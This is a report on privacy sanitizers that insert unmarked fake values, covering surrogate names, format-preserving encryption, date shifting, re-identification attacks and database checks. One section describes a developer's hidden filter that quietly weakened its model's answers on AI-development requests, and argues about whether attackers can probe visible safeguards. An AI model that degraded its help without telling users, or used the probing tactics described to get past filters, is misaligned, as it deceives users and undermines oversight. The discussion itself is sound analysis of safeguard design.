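# Fake values inserted by safety filters, and their effects on databases, analyses and AI agents

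## How sanitizers replace sensitive values

A sanitizer is software that finds sensitive values in data and removes or replaces them before the data is passed on. Hospitals run sanitizers on clinical notes before researchers read them, companies run them on customer tables before testers load them, and some people now run one on their own computer to clean a prompt before sending it to a chatbot. Many sanitizers leave a visible gap, while others insert a surrogate, which is a realistic fake of the same type, such as another person's name, a phone number with the right number of digits, or a date some years away from the true one. A surrogate is an unmarked replacement if nothing in the data or its metadata identifies it as fake. A database, a statistical analysis or an AI agent (a language model that acts by calling other software) may then process it as real.

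A fake value inserted by a filter differs from a hallucination, which is a false statement produced by the language model itself. The filter inserts the value on purpose before the model runs, and somebody may still have the original. A model that repeats a fake phone number is copying its source correctly, so the usual check for hallucination, comparing the answer with the source document, doesn't detect the fake.

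### Where the filter sits and what it looks for

Sanitizers operate where data passes from a trusted place to a less trusted one. Databases are often sanitized during export. The database extension PostgreSQL Anonymizer, for example, can write an "anonymous dump", a file in which masked values replace the real ones. Chatbot prompts are sanitized on the user's own device. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026) describes a filter, VTR, that rewrites a prompt locally, sends only the rewritten text to the remote model, and restores the original values in the answer.

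Agents pass data through more places where it can leak. *BodhiPromptShield* (Ma, Wu and Yan, 2026) describes a reimbursement assistant that reads an invoice, looks up company policy, keeps notes in memory and then calls an expense tool. If an account number enters this process unfiltered, it can end up in the search query, the notes, the tool call and the log. The paper's filter replaces sensitive values before any of these copies are made. It keeps the originals in a mapping table, a private record of which replacement stands for which value, until an authorized step needs them.

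A sanitizer first detects sensitive values, then replaces them. In a table, detection can start from the column headings. SynthoHive's *Privacy Guardrails*, the manual of a toolkit for synthetic data, describes searching for headings such as "ssn" or "dob" and testing randomly sampled rows against known patterns. A column counts as sensitive when more than half of its non-empty sampled values match. Free text has no headings, so filters combine patterns with a model trained to recognize names and places. Adding patterns for the shapes of numbers raised the share of Social Security, phone and card numbers that Elmahallawy and colleagues' detector found in their test documents from 42.9% to 95.6%.

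Loose patterns also match values they shouldn't. One such pattern treats any run of eleven digits as an identity number, so the filter could replace an order number of that length with a different one. Detectors can also miss part of a value. Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer*, the documentation of an open-source sanitizer, gives the example of a detector that recognises only the first word of "Inigo Montoya", which produces the output "<NAME> Montoya". The visible tag makes this error obvious, whereas a surrogate would hide it by producing a complete, plausible name that is still half real.

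### One record in four forms

Take an invented patient, Margaret Ellis, who takes warfarin, a blood thinner. A sanitizer could pass her record on in any of these forms:

| Field | Original | Deleted | Redacted | Typed placeholders | Surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Margaret Ellis | | [REDACTED] | [PERSON_1] | Joan Whitaker |
| Birth date | 14 March 1961 | | [REDACTED] | [DATE_1] | 2 February 1952 |
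| Phone | 0113 496 0142 | | [REDACTED] | [PHONE_1] | 0117 496 0385 |
| Postcode | LS8 2QX | | [REDACTED] | [POSTCODE_1] | BS6 7TN |
| Daily warfarin dose | 3 mg | | [REDACTED] | [DOSE_1] | 5 mg |

The table is based on a strict policy that treats both identifiers and health details as sensitive. A filter that looks only for identifiers would leave the dose unchanged.

Deletion leaves blanks, and a reader can't tell whether the filter removed the phone number or the clinic never had one. Redaction shows that something is gone, but if a note mentions Ellis and her daughter, both become [REDACTED]. Typed placeholders distinguish them as [PERSON_1] and [PERSON_2]. The last column looks like an ordinary patient's record, with an ordinary dose of 5 mg.

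Products can use the same name for different operations. The "redact" operator in Microsoft's Presidio removes the text and leaves no sign of the removal, which this report calls deletion. Microsoft's *What is the de-identification service?* describes a separate clinical product in which REDACT replaces the value with its type.

Defaults also vary. Presidio writes a tag such as <PHONE_NUMBER> unless a developer asks for surrogates, while LangChain's *PresidioAnonymizer*, a wrapper for using Presidio in language-model applications, inserts fake values by default. Two teams with the same detection engine can therefore end up with visibly different data without either having chosen this. Microsoft recommends surrogates as best practice in its clinical service, partly because a real name that the detector missed is harder to pick out among fakes. The service has processed millions of patient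 transcripts and notes for the company's clinical documentation assistant, according to *How Microsoft Dragon Copilot Uses The Azure Health Data Services De-Identification Service* (leakassab, 2025), a post on Microsoft's healthcare blog.

### Fake names: random draws and consistent mapping

The simplest way to make a surrogate is to draw one from a list. Faker, an open-source Python library, holds lists of names, addresses and other data types for many countries. Each request for a name returns a new random one, and by default common names come up more often than rare ones. In Microsoft's *Privacy by Design*, a tutorial for data engineers, Presidio finds the sensitive values and Faker supplies the replacements. SynthoHive's sanitizer also reads the country from the same row, so a customer in Japan gets a Japanese phone number.

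If a note mentions Margaret Ellis three times, drawing a random fake for each mention can turn her into three women. Consistent mapping fixes this by giving the same input the same fake every time. A filter can do this by remembering its earlier choices or by computing the fake from the input. Dalibo's *PostgreSQL Anonymizer 0.6* (2020), the release announcement for the database extension, describes pseudonymization functions that use the second method. They always return the same fake for a given seed and an optional salt, an extra string that changes the result.

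VTR combines the two. For a name, the filter computes

position = HMAC(session key, type, counter, name) mod (length of the list)

where HMAC is a keyed hash, a function that turns any text into a number nobody can predict without the key. The filter takes the list entry at that position. If it has already given that entry to someone else, it raises the counter by one and tries again, so two people never share a fake name. This precaution matters in practice: on the same documents Prεεmpt, an earlier system that the VTR team tested for comparison, produced 875 collisions among names, and VTR produced none. Because nobody can run a hash backwards, VTR also stores each pair in a "vault" on the user's device and erases it when the session ends.

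A sanitizer that replaces values consistently does so only within a limited scope. In VTR, that scope is one session. In the paper's example, Marie Curie becomes Ágnes Orosz under one session key and Lucie Musil under another. In Microsoft's clinical service, the scope is one batch of documents, so if Ellis's notes are split between two batches, the output may seem to describe two patients.

VTR also assigns surrogates to strings, so a person who is referred to in several ways can get several fake names. It ignores capitalization, so MARIE CURIE is still Ágnes Orosz, but "Marie" alone becomes Taru, and Pierre Curie becomes Carlo Krogh. A reader of the sanitized text couldn't tell that the Curies were married, or that Taru and Ágnes were the same woman. Surrogates for organisations lose even more information. In a question about which degrees suit a future technical leader at Boeing, VTR replaced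 Johns Hopkins University, so the remote model received a question about "Data Science from Rivera, Thomas and Arroyo". The surrogate is still an organisation, but its name suggests a law firm rather than a university.

### Fake numbers: format-preserving encryption

Sanitizers can replace numbers without a list by using format-preserving encryption. Dworkin and Mouha (2025) explain the method with a Social Security number in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, a draft standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The number has nine decimal digits, so it is below one billion. Ordinary encryption works on bits, and its output, converted back to decimal, may exceed one billion and no longer fit the field. Format-preserving encryption returns nine digits, so old databases that can't accept a longer field can store the result. Anyone with the key can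 reverse it without a mapping table.

VTR uses FF1, the method in that draft. It extracts the digits, encrypts them and puts the new digits back between the original hyphens and spaces, so 479-13-8850 becomes 790-88-0367. It leaves a leading country code unchanged. The result keeps the original format but may not be a valid number. Only 8.5% of VTR's fake card numbers were valid, because a card number ends in a check digit that matches the other digits only by chance after encryption. The figures were 13.3% for phone numbers and 48.0% for Social Security numbers.

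Only 73,049 of the hundred million possible eight-digit strings are dates between 1900 and 2099, so encrypting a date's digits directly would rarely produce a plausible date. VTR instead numbers the days and encrypts the day's number. For example, 24 July 1985 is day 31,250, which encrypts to 17,074, or 1 October 1946. When a result falls outside the calendar, the filter encrypts it again until it falls inside. The method also preserves ambiguity: 10/03/1976 can mean March or October, and its surrogate, 06/07/2033, can mean June or July. In the draft standard, Dworkin and Mouha prohibit using FF1 on small sets of values, which earlier guidance only advised against. This may be a problem for dates, because 73,049 days is not a large set.

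The detector also classifies ages and times of day as dates. These fit none of the cases above, so VTR replaces their digits one at a time. In one example, 18:13 becomes 48:01, which is visibly not a valid time. "53 years old" could become any two-digit age, which would be harder to notice.

### Fake dates: shifting

Encrypting each date separately has a worse effect because it can reverse the order of events. Elmahallawy and colleagues found this in a real chatbot prompt, which described an article from 12 August 2014 with an update on 6 January 2017. Encryption changed the dates to 30 December 1981 and 4 March 1909, putting the update seventy-two years before the article.

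Date shifting avoids this by moving every date of one patient, or one document, by the same secret number of days. In the base version that Cohen, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the effects of pseudonymisation on epidemiological research reliability*, tested on Paris hospital records, each date t becomes

t′ = t + δ

with δ a random whole number of days between −Δ and +Δ, one draw per patient. The interval between two dates survives because the offset cancels:

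t′₂ − t′₁ = (t₂ + δ) − (t₁ + δ) = t₂ − t₁

Most random values of δ change both the weekday and the season, because the weekday stays the same only if δ is a multiple of 7, and the season only if δ is close to a whole number of years.

VTR's clinical example uses δ = −3,328 days, a little over nine years. A visit on Thursday 30 July 2026 moves to Monday 19 June 2017, and a follow-up on 15 September 2026 moves to 5 August 2017. The two visits are 47 days apart both before and after the shift. The same offset produced Margaret Ellis's surrogate birth date in the table above. Her age at every visit stays correct as long as the visit dates move too, but calculating her age from today's date gives a result nine years too high.

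VTR deliberately discards the original weekday and season when it shifts a date. The filter picks an offset of up to 4,000 days in either direction, excluding multiples of 7 and anything within 15 days of a whole number of years, which leaves 6,322 of 8,001 candidates. Clinic visits cluster on certain weekdays and respiratory illness clusters in winter, so a surviving pattern could help an outsider detect the shift.

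Other designers chose date shifts that are easier to notice. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* describes moving each patient's dates to between 2100 and 2200 while keeping the day of the week and the approximate season. The birth dates of patients over 89 were also moved, so these patients now appear to be more than 300 years old. Readers are unlikely to mistake a hospital date in 2150 for a real one, but they could miss a nine-year shift. Microsoft's clinical service shifts dates within a 45-day window and swaps holidays for others close in season, leakassab writes.

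Using a different offset for each patient causes another kind of damage in analyses across patients. *A Bayesian spatio‐temporal approach for real‐time detection of disease outbreaks* describes how disease-outbreak researchers received emergency-department visits with altered dates and found the visits spread evenly over the week, although Mondays are normally much busier. They had to ask for the true dates. *Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases* notes that the offsets also prevent researchers from studying how patients delayed each other on a crowded day, because patients who were there on the same day no longer share a date.

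Shifting also leaves one date behind: today. In the VTR example the true date is 13 August 2026, so the follow-up is still to come. After the shift it lies nine years in the past. One remedy is to cap the offset so that no date crosses the present, which in this case allows a move of only 27 days. The other is to shift "today" as well and tell the model that it is 3 July 2017. Elmahallawy and colleagues tried these on 97 documents with a small Llama model:

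| Dates the model saw | Put two dates in the right order | Sorted both correctly into past and future |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 100% | 73.2% |
| Encrypted one by one | 53.6% | 24.7% |
| Shifted | 100% | 5.2% |
| Shifted, with a capped offset | 97.9% | 75.3% |
| Shifted, with "today" shifted too | 100% | 77.3% |

Shifting the current date by the same offset as the other dates works best but gives the least protection. A provider that knows the real date can subtract it from the stated one to find the offset, then use the offset to recover every date in the document.

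### How much VTR catches

On 10,000 template-generated documents, VTR's detector missed 240 of 11,322 annotated values, a recall of 97.9%. The filter changed 95.2% of the values it detected and could reverse 99.9% of those changes exactly, though in live use restoration depends on the model repeating the surrogate unaltered. The filter did worse on 664 real chatbot requests, where 27.0% of the sensitive values still went out in plain text, compared with 95.1% with no filter. Another system, which writes placeholders, leaked the same share when given the same detector, so the leaks come mostly from detection and not from the choice of replacement.

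Because of that 27%, VTR's output mixes real and fake values. Nothing marks which are which, so even a reader who knows the filter has run can't assume every name is fake.

In the tests of whole conversations, the model's instructions also included a notice that any names, numbers and dates were "SYNTHETIC PLACEHOLDERS (not real personal data) inserted for privacy", although the individual values were unmarked. In a trial on 40 sanitized prompts, adding this notice reduced refusals from 22 to 16 and increased the number of surrogates the model repeated from 31 to 52, out of 137.

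### Secrets, which some tools will not fake

textsift's *Faker mode playground*, the demonstration page of a privacy filter that runs in the browser, offers surrogates for names, emails and dates but makes an exception for passwords' machine equivalents: API keys, access tokens and private keys, the strings by which one program proves to another that it may enter. These always come out as [secret]. The developers give two reasons. Other code might treat a credible fake key as real, and attackers could collect the fakes to learn what the real keys look like. Developers who need fake keys for tests should, on their advice, generate them separately and explicitly. They also recommend visible markers over surrogates for filtering text on its way to a language model, which is the very job VTR does with surrogates.

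The second reason is weaker, because many services publish the format of their keys. The first applies to much more than keys. Code that tries a fake key will usually get an error from the server, but a program that reads a warfarin dose of 5 mg where the record had 3 mg will get no error.

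## The case for leaving replacements unmarked

Designers leave surrogates unmarked mainly because detectors miss some real values. Suppose a filter catches Margaret Ellis's name in a clinic note but misses her daughter's. With placeholders the note reads "[PERSON_1] came in with her daughter Hannah", and anyone can see that Hannah is a real name. With surrogates it reads "Joan Whitaker came in with her daughter Hannah", and the reader has no obvious way to tell which name is fake, or whether both are. Researchers who work on clinical text call this "hiding in plain sight". Designers also choose surrogates because much software rejects placeholders. Some filter makers argue that attackers have more trouble testing a filter that doesn't show when it has acted.

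### Hiding missed names among fake ones

If a filter catches 95 of the 100 names in a set of notes and replaces them with tags, the five names that remain are all real. *Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings* calls tagging insecure because a malicious reader can simply collect the names that are left, and a large set of notes will almost certainly contain some. If the filter replaces the 95 names with surrogates instead, the notes still contain 100 names, of which five are real. A reader who can't tell them apart and picks one has a 5% chance of picking a real name.

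That 5% is simply the filter's miss rate. If the filter catches a share r of the names, the chance that a visible name is real is

1 with tags, and 1 − r with surrogates

so surrogates hide the misses of a good filter much better than those of a poor one. For VTR's output on real chatbot requests, that chance is about 27%. Bao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability*, tested a commercial filter that replaced only 52.2% of the annotated identifiers in a set of Spanish case reports. There the odds are nearly even.

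Carrell, Malin and colleagues (2012) proposed the method in *Hiding in plain sight* and ran a pilot. An automated system de-identified 31 oncology notes and 50 family-practice notes. Two trained chart abstractors and an informaticist then read them. The surrogates concealed about 90% of the identifiers that the system had missed. Good filters at the time caught 94–98% of identifiers, leaving 2–6% exposed. Concealing 90% of those would reduce the exposed share to 0.2–0.6%, so the team suggested that the effective rate could exceed 99%. They also asked for larger and more rigorous tests.

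The results of those tests were less reassuring. In one, four readers looked for leaks in 200 documents from two healthcare organisations and found 26.8% of the leaks. They found 45% of the leaked organisation names but only 23% of the patient names and 9% of the ages. When they flagged a value as real, they were right 37.2% of the time, well above the 5% expected from a blind guess in the example.

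Software did better than the human readers. In a "parrot attack", the attacker trains a detector to imitate the hospital's filter and uses it to narrow down which identifiers the filter probably missed. On a set of 800 outpatient notes, such an attacker correctly picked out 211 of 310 leaked identifiers, or 68%, and wrongly flagged 191 surrogates. Applied to the 100 names above, the three results give:

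| What the filter writes, and who reads it | Real names exposed, of the 5 missed | Names still protected, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Tags, any reader | 5 | 95 |
| Surrogates, pilot readers | 0.5 | 99.5 |
| Surrogates, four determined readers | 1.3 | 98.7 |
| Surrogates, parrot attack | 3.4 | 96.6 |

The studies counted every kind of identifier and used different notes, so the table shows only the rough scale. Surrogates did better than tags in every row, and even the parrot attacker was wrong about nearly half of the values it flagged. But the benefit was much smaller than the pilot suggested.

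One reason is that missed names often don't look like fake ones. A filter tends to miss values that are hard to recognise. When Bao and colleagues ran eleven detectors over the original documents, the detectors found 75.9% of the values that the commercial filter had replaced, but only 59.3% of those it had missed. Surrogates from standard lists tend to be easy to recognise. Presidio found Faker's fake values slightly more often than the real ones they replaced. *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* reports that Stanford Medicine, which uses hiding in plain sight on its clinical notes, matches replacement names to a person's gender but not their ethnicity. A missed Vietnamese name could therefore stand out if the rest of the family's names had been replaced with English ones.

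The 5% also applies only to a reader who has no particular person in mind. Somebody who suspects that Margaret Ellis was a patient can search for her name. If the filter draws its 95 surrogates from a list of 10,000 full names, the chance that any of them is "Margaret Ellis" is below 1%, so a match is strong evidence that she is in the data.

Consistent surrogates can also make a missed name easier to spot. If a note mentions Margaret Ellis six times and the filter changes only five of those mentions to Joan Whitaker, a reader can guess that the name appearing once is real. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* (Osborne, Trotter and colleagues, 2025) proposes varying the surrogate within the document. At each new mention, the software either keeps the last fake name or draws another, with equal probability. The note might then contain Joan Whitaker twice, Susan Cole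 twice, Ruth Palmer once and Margaret Ellis once, so the real name doesn't stand out.

They simulated this on real hospital notes. They counted any missed mention as a leak when the surrogate was consistent, but when surrogates changed, they counted a leak only if the real name appeared more often than the most repeated fake. At a miss rate of one mention in a thousand, changing the surrogates cut the share of documents with a leak from 27.1% to 0.1%. (Even this miss rate matters, because documents in their main collection average about 410 critical identifiers each.) At a higher miss rate, the share fell only from 94.2% to 57.7%. These figures depend on how a leak is defined, since nobody tried to find the real names. Changing surrogates also gives one patient several names in the same note, which consistent mapping avoids. Modern deep-learning models extracted information about equally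 well from either version, but some older methods did worse.

No fake name can hide a person's identity if the surrounding facts reveal it. Osborne and colleagues cite an experiment by Patsakis and Lykousas with descriptions of 20 celebrities. The language model GPT-3 recognised the subject in 72.6% of the original descriptions and in none after consistent replacement. After simple changes to the prompt, it recognised the subject in 69.4% of the descriptions with replacements.

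Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, found a case where surrogates seemed to protect people much better than placeholders. They gave a language model a passage from a court judgment and ten candidate names, one of them correct. The model chose correctly 99.5% of the time with the original text, 34% with placeholders and 11% with surrogates, compared with 10% for random guessing. Their explanation is that the model had probably seen these public judgments in training, and that a surrogate interferes with recall of the real name by supplying a conflicting one, which a placeholder does not. But an attacker who knows how the filter works can turn the surrogates back into placeholders, and on the judgments this reproduced the placeholder version character for character.

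In their tests, people were exposed mostly through names that detection had missed. When Maier and colleagues combined thirteen detectors and replaced whatever any of them flagged, only one of 2,800 mentions of people in German clinical letters stayed in clear text. The researchers had inserted the names themselves, so ordinary letters may be harder. With so few missed names, unmarked replacements have little left to hide. But the combination also flagged about 13% of the words that were not identifiers, and 38% in a collection of e-mails. Replacing all of these with unmarked surrogates hides the false alarms as well as the missed names.

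### Software that expects a real-looking value

A date column rejects [DATE_1], and a program that searches for names won't find one in [PERSON_1]. Maier and colleagues measured the second problem by running the same name-recognition model over the clinical letters before and after replacement. On a scale where 1 means identical output, agreement with the original was 0.611 for surrogates and 0.004 for placeholders. Most of that gap arises because the model never labels [PERSON] as a name, so every placeholder counts as a disagreement. Placeholders did less damage than surrogates in classifying the sections of a letter, where the score fell from 0.749 to 0.711 with placeholders and to 0.677 with surrogates.

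Surrogates also suit teams that run a second detector as a backup to the first filter. Bao and colleagues found that their detectors recognised 75.9% of the original values and 74.7% of the surrogates. When they used asterisks instead, Presidio and a detector trained on clinical notes found 5% or fewer. This may not matter, since asterisks leave nothing to protect. The low detection rate is also easy to fix. Adding one sentence to a small language model's prompt, explaining that asterisks mark removed data, raised its detection rate from 6–58% to 55–77%, depending on the documents. A simple search pattern would find nearly all the asterisks.

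A value can have the right form and still mislead. Bao and colleagues also had three small language models answer questions about 250 Spanish case reports. Replacement barely affected questions about diagnosis, whichever method they used. Questions about the patient's age group were different:

| Replacement | Loss of accuracy on age group |
|---|---|
| Commercial filter's surrogates | up to 2.4 points |
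| Asterisks | 5–7 points |
| Faker's random ages | 14–23 points |

If a filter leaves an age blank, a model can probably estimate it from the rest of the report, whereas a random age gives the model a wrong answer to copy.

Surrogates are the only practical choice for some jobs. Nobody can test a name detector on notes that contain no names, so *SHIELD* (2026), a collection of real clinical notes for such tests, contains realistic substitute names, and record numbers with the same length and structure as the originals. Compatibility is a reason to insert a value in the right format, but that value can still be marked as fake. For example, a date column can hold 2 February 1952 while a second column flags the date as fake.

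### Filters that are harder to probe

People who want to get past a filter often submit many inputs and watch which ones it catches. A visible notice helps them by showing whether each attempt was caught. The AI company Anthropic used this argument in June 2026 to explain a hidden filter on its language model Claude Fable 5. That filter weakened the model's answers rather than inserting placeholders or fake values into data, but like unmarked replacement, it gave users no notice.

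Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with filters for several sensitive subjects. When a filter flagged a question about cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it, and the user saw a notice. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, a 319-page document of safety disclosures, on how Anthropic would handle requests about "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large language models. Fable itself would answer these requests, but less effectively, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". The possible methods included rewriting the prompt, steering vectors (which shift a model's internal activity while it runs) and fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic expected these safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

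Anthropic imposed the restriction because it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already banned the use of Claude to build competing models, but a ban does little to stop the developers most willing to break it. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's later explanation for keeping the restriction invisible: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", and making them robust takes time. Anthropic could aim an invisible filter more narrowly and release it quickly, with few false positives.

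The essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) gives the best case for leaving replacements unmarked. Automated attacks use the filter's response to each attempt to improve the next prompt, and an answer only slightly worse than usual gives them much less to work with. The essay also questions why, if silence protects so well, Anthropic used visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse seems more serious. One reader of the essay expected a well-funded state team to recognise the weakened answers within hours. Another doubted this because a team that had never seen the model's full-strength answers would have nothing to compare them with.

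Critics reacted within hours of the release. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quoted Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, who called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who called it "secret sabotage". Some critics objected to any restriction on AI research, but Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters, however frustrating, and called the hidden one the damaging part.

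The practical objection concerned false positives. When a visible filter blocks a harmless request, users complain and the developer can correct the mistake, but users can't report a mistake they don't know about. The filter was aimed at 0.03% of traffic, but researchers whose work came anywhere near the subject couldn't tell whether it covered them, and people came to doubt many answers it had never changed. Several of the essay writer's friends in AI safety were reluctant to use Fable at all.

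On 10 June, one day after the release, Anthropic told reporters that it would make the filter visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson said. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), revised on 11 June, describes the new behaviour. In the Claude apps, Opus answers a flagged request and the user sees which model replied. On the API, which other software uses to call the model, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a reason with a machine-readable category. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the restriction stayed and that the company now also cited national security. The revised system card confirms that the first version of the filter modified Fable's own capabilities. The article incorrectly describes that version, too, as a switch to a weaker model, which the original system card had ruled out.

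Showing users when the filter acted had a drawback. Anthropic warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the filter. One reader of the essay soon encountered one when Fable switched to Opus while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The work was good enough that this reader would not have known about the switch without the notice.

The probing argument is weaker for sanitizers than it was for Fable, because anyone who can submit text to a sanitizer can compare the output with the input. Someone who submits "Margaret Ellis" and gets back "Joan Whitaker" can tell that the filter replaced the name, even without a label. Leaving out the label hides the replacement only from people and programs that see the output without the input. Some of them may be attackers, but they also include the analysts and AI agents most likely to mistake the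 fake value for a real one.

### Keeping the marks in a separate channel

Hiding in plain sight requires that outsiders can't tell which values are fake, but the hospital can still tell its own analysts. It can release text with no visible marks and give only trusted recipients a separate list of the surrogates' positions. Unlike the mapping table, this list doesn't contain the originals. An analyst who has it can learn that Ellis's warfarin dose is fake without learning the true dose or her real name.

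The tools for this largely exist. Osborne and colleagues' software pairs each note with a separate file that lists the position and type of each identifier, and it updates the positions as it inserts surrogates. *SHIELD* also recalculates every position after replacement, because a longer or shorter name shifts the text after it. In *SHIELD*, the positions serve as an answer key for testing detectors, but a hospital could use the same kind of record to warn its analysts about the replacements.

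The list needs careful protection because anyone who has both the list and the text can cross out the 95 surrogates in the example, leaving the five real names as exposed as they would be with tags. Sharing the list more widely therefore prevents more mistakes but makes the real names easier to find.

A general notice avoids this trade-off. Osborne and colleagues' software adds a header to each file stating that synthetic text has replaced the identifying information. The reader learns that the file contains fakes but not which values they are, so the chance of picking a real name stays at 5%. The header also covers cases where a surrogate happens to match a real person. In *Use of “Hidden in Plain Sight” de-identification methodology in electronic healthcare data*, Farrow, Wilde and colleagues (2022) judged this risk to be minimal in Scottish records. The parrot attacker already knew that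 the notes contained surrogates, so keeping the filter secret would help only against a much less informed attacker.

Some values also need hiding much less than others. If the filter misses Ellis's name, the name alone can identify her, which is a good reason to surround it with unmarked fakes. Her real dose of 3 mg would identify almost nobody, so a filter that replaces it could mark the fake openly with little risk to her privacy. If the hospital prefers to record that replacement on the separate list, any program that acts on the dose needs the list too.

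## How fake values pass database checks

A database tests Joan Whitaker's record before storing it, but the record can pass every test because the tests check only whether each value could be real. The database has no copy of Margaret Ellis's record to compare it with.

### What the checks test

| Check | Example of a rule | [REDACTED] | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | The birth date is a date | Fails | 2 February 1952 passes |
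| Format | A phone number has 11 digits and starts with 0 | Fails | 0117 496 0385 passes |
| Range | A daily warfarin dose is between 0.5 and 20 mg | Fails | 5 mg passes |
| Checksum | The last digit of a card number fits the others | Fails | Passes if the filter calculates the last digit |
| Uniqueness | No two patients share a record number | Fails from the second row on | Passes if the filter never repeats a fake |
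| Foreign key | Each prescription's patient number exists in the patient table | Fails, or links every prescription to one patient | Passes if the filter uses the same fake in both tables |
| Cross-field | The area code fits the postcode | Fails | A Bristol number with a Bristol postcode passes |

A text column with no further rules, such as a name field, will accept [REDACTED]. The tag also satisfies a NOT NULL rule, which forbids missing values. In most other columns it causes an error, and somebody has to look at the row.

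Checksums catch typing errors, but anyone can calculate them, so a filter can generate fake values that always pass. For a card number, the filter takes every digit except the last and doubles every other one, starting with the rightmost. It subtracts 9 from any result above 9, adds everything up, and chooses the last digit that brings the total to a multiple of 10. For a short number beginning 4539148, the sum is 41, so the last digit must be 9. A random last digit, such as VTR's encryption produces, is right about one time in ten.

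Carelessly designed filters produce values that fail the uniqueness and foreign-key checks. If a filter draws a new random number each time patient 20417 appears, the number in the prescription table no longer matches the one in the patient table, and the database rejects the prescription. Consistent mapping fixes this. Format-preserving encryption also fixes it, because with a single key it always turns 20417 into the same number and never gives two patients the same number.

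Fake values have more trouble satisfying rules that relate one field to another. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) lists 35 kinds of error in database tables, including violations of rules in which one field determines another, as a birth date determines an age. A filter that picks a fake city and a fake country separately can pair Osaka with France. SynthoHive's sanitizer avoids some of these errors by reading the country from the same row.

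### Missing values in disguise

*The Problem of Disguised Missing Data* (Pearson, 2006) describes what happens when people store unknown or inapplicable answers as valid values. One of its examples is a widely used set of diabetes records from Pima women in the United States. The data repository's index lists no missing values, but according to the R Project's documentation, some of the women have a recorded blood pressure or body mass index of 0.

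Zero is at least impossible for a living patient, but Hua and Pei, who built an early detector, were concerned with values that look normal. For example, a web form may record "male" or "January 1" when the user skips the question. In *FAHES* (2018), Qahtan, Elmagarmid and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen tables by hand, many from government sites, and found disguised missing values in more than half.

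Pearson argued that these values do more harm than blanks. An analyst can count blanks, leave them out or fill them with estimates. If two patients have readings of 70 and 80 and a third reading is blank, the average is 75. If the third is stored as 0, the average is 50, and the analyst has no sign that it needs correcting. Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, similarly argue that when an AI agent prepares data, a crash gets investigated at once, but a wrong result that looks normal may go unnoticed through weeks of later work.

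Validation rules can themselves produce disguised values, because people who can't leave a field empty type something that the form will accept. In the catalog's example, a new employee hasn't supplied a tax number, so the record contains 12 345 678 901. This has the right format and satisfies NOT NULL. Bhadauria and colleagues define a disguised missing value formally as one for which

t.a.v = M(⊥) and t.a.v ∈ dom(a)

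Here t.a.v is the value stored in row t and column a, M(⊥) is whatever represents a real-world blank, and dom(a) is the set of values column a permits.

A surrogate doesn't strictly meet this definition, because the original value isn't missing. The clinic still has Ellis's dose, so the catalog would class the 5 mg as an incorrect value within the permitted range, like a salary of 10,000 recorded for someone who earns 54,000. But a reader who can't get the original is in the same position as one whose data never contained it. The catalog also says that disguised missing data can come from people entering fake values for privacy, which a sanitizer does automatically.

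### How FAHES looks for disguised values

FAHES runs three kinds of test on each column and gives a person the combined list of suspicious values.

One test checks for unusual patterns. The software replaces each character with its class, so "Male" becomes one capital followed by three small letters. It then merges similar patterns and flags any that cover less than 1% of the column's distinct values. In a column of 5,000 different phone numbers, [REDACTED] is one distinct value with a pattern of its own, so the software flags it. A related test checks for repetition within a value, as in 5555555555.

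Another test looks for numbers far from the rest. A fake value such as 0 may occur so often that an ordinary outlier detector treats it as a common reading. FAHES therefore removes the suspected value from the column, fits a smooth curve to the distribution of the remaining numbers and measures the curve's height at the removed value. Very few real blood pressures are near 0, so the curve is very low there and FAHES flags the value.

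The last test is for plausible values. Suppose a form offers "male" as its default and many women leave it unchanged. The rows marked "male" will then include people who resemble the table as a whole. FAHES takes each frequent value, selects the rows that contain it, and calculates

S = average of 1 / (1 + |I_all − I_selected|)

where I measures how much more often a row's values occur together than they would by chance, first in the whole table and then in the selected rows. If the two agree, S is close to 1 and the value is suspicious.

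Qahtan and colleagues tested the system on 32 tables in which they had labelled the disguised values by hand:

| Source of the tables | Tables | Share of disguised values found | Share of flagged values that were disguised | Found by the test for plausible values alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI machine-learning repository | 4 | 95.2% | 38.4% | 42.9% |
| data.gov | 10 | 97.8% | 48.4% | 68.9% |
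| data.gov.uk | 3 | 87.0% | 38.5% | 21.7% |
| MIT data warehouse | 9 | 92.9% | 37.1% | 21.4% |
| mass.gov | 6 | 72.5% | 52.2% | 41.3% |

FAHES found most of the disguised values, but about half or more of its warnings were false. The team accepted this because a person only has to check a short list. The figures count each distinct value once, so a −1 that fills 10,000 rows counts the same as one that fills five. Percentages in the last column are out of all disguised values, including the odd-looking ones that this test isn't designed to find.

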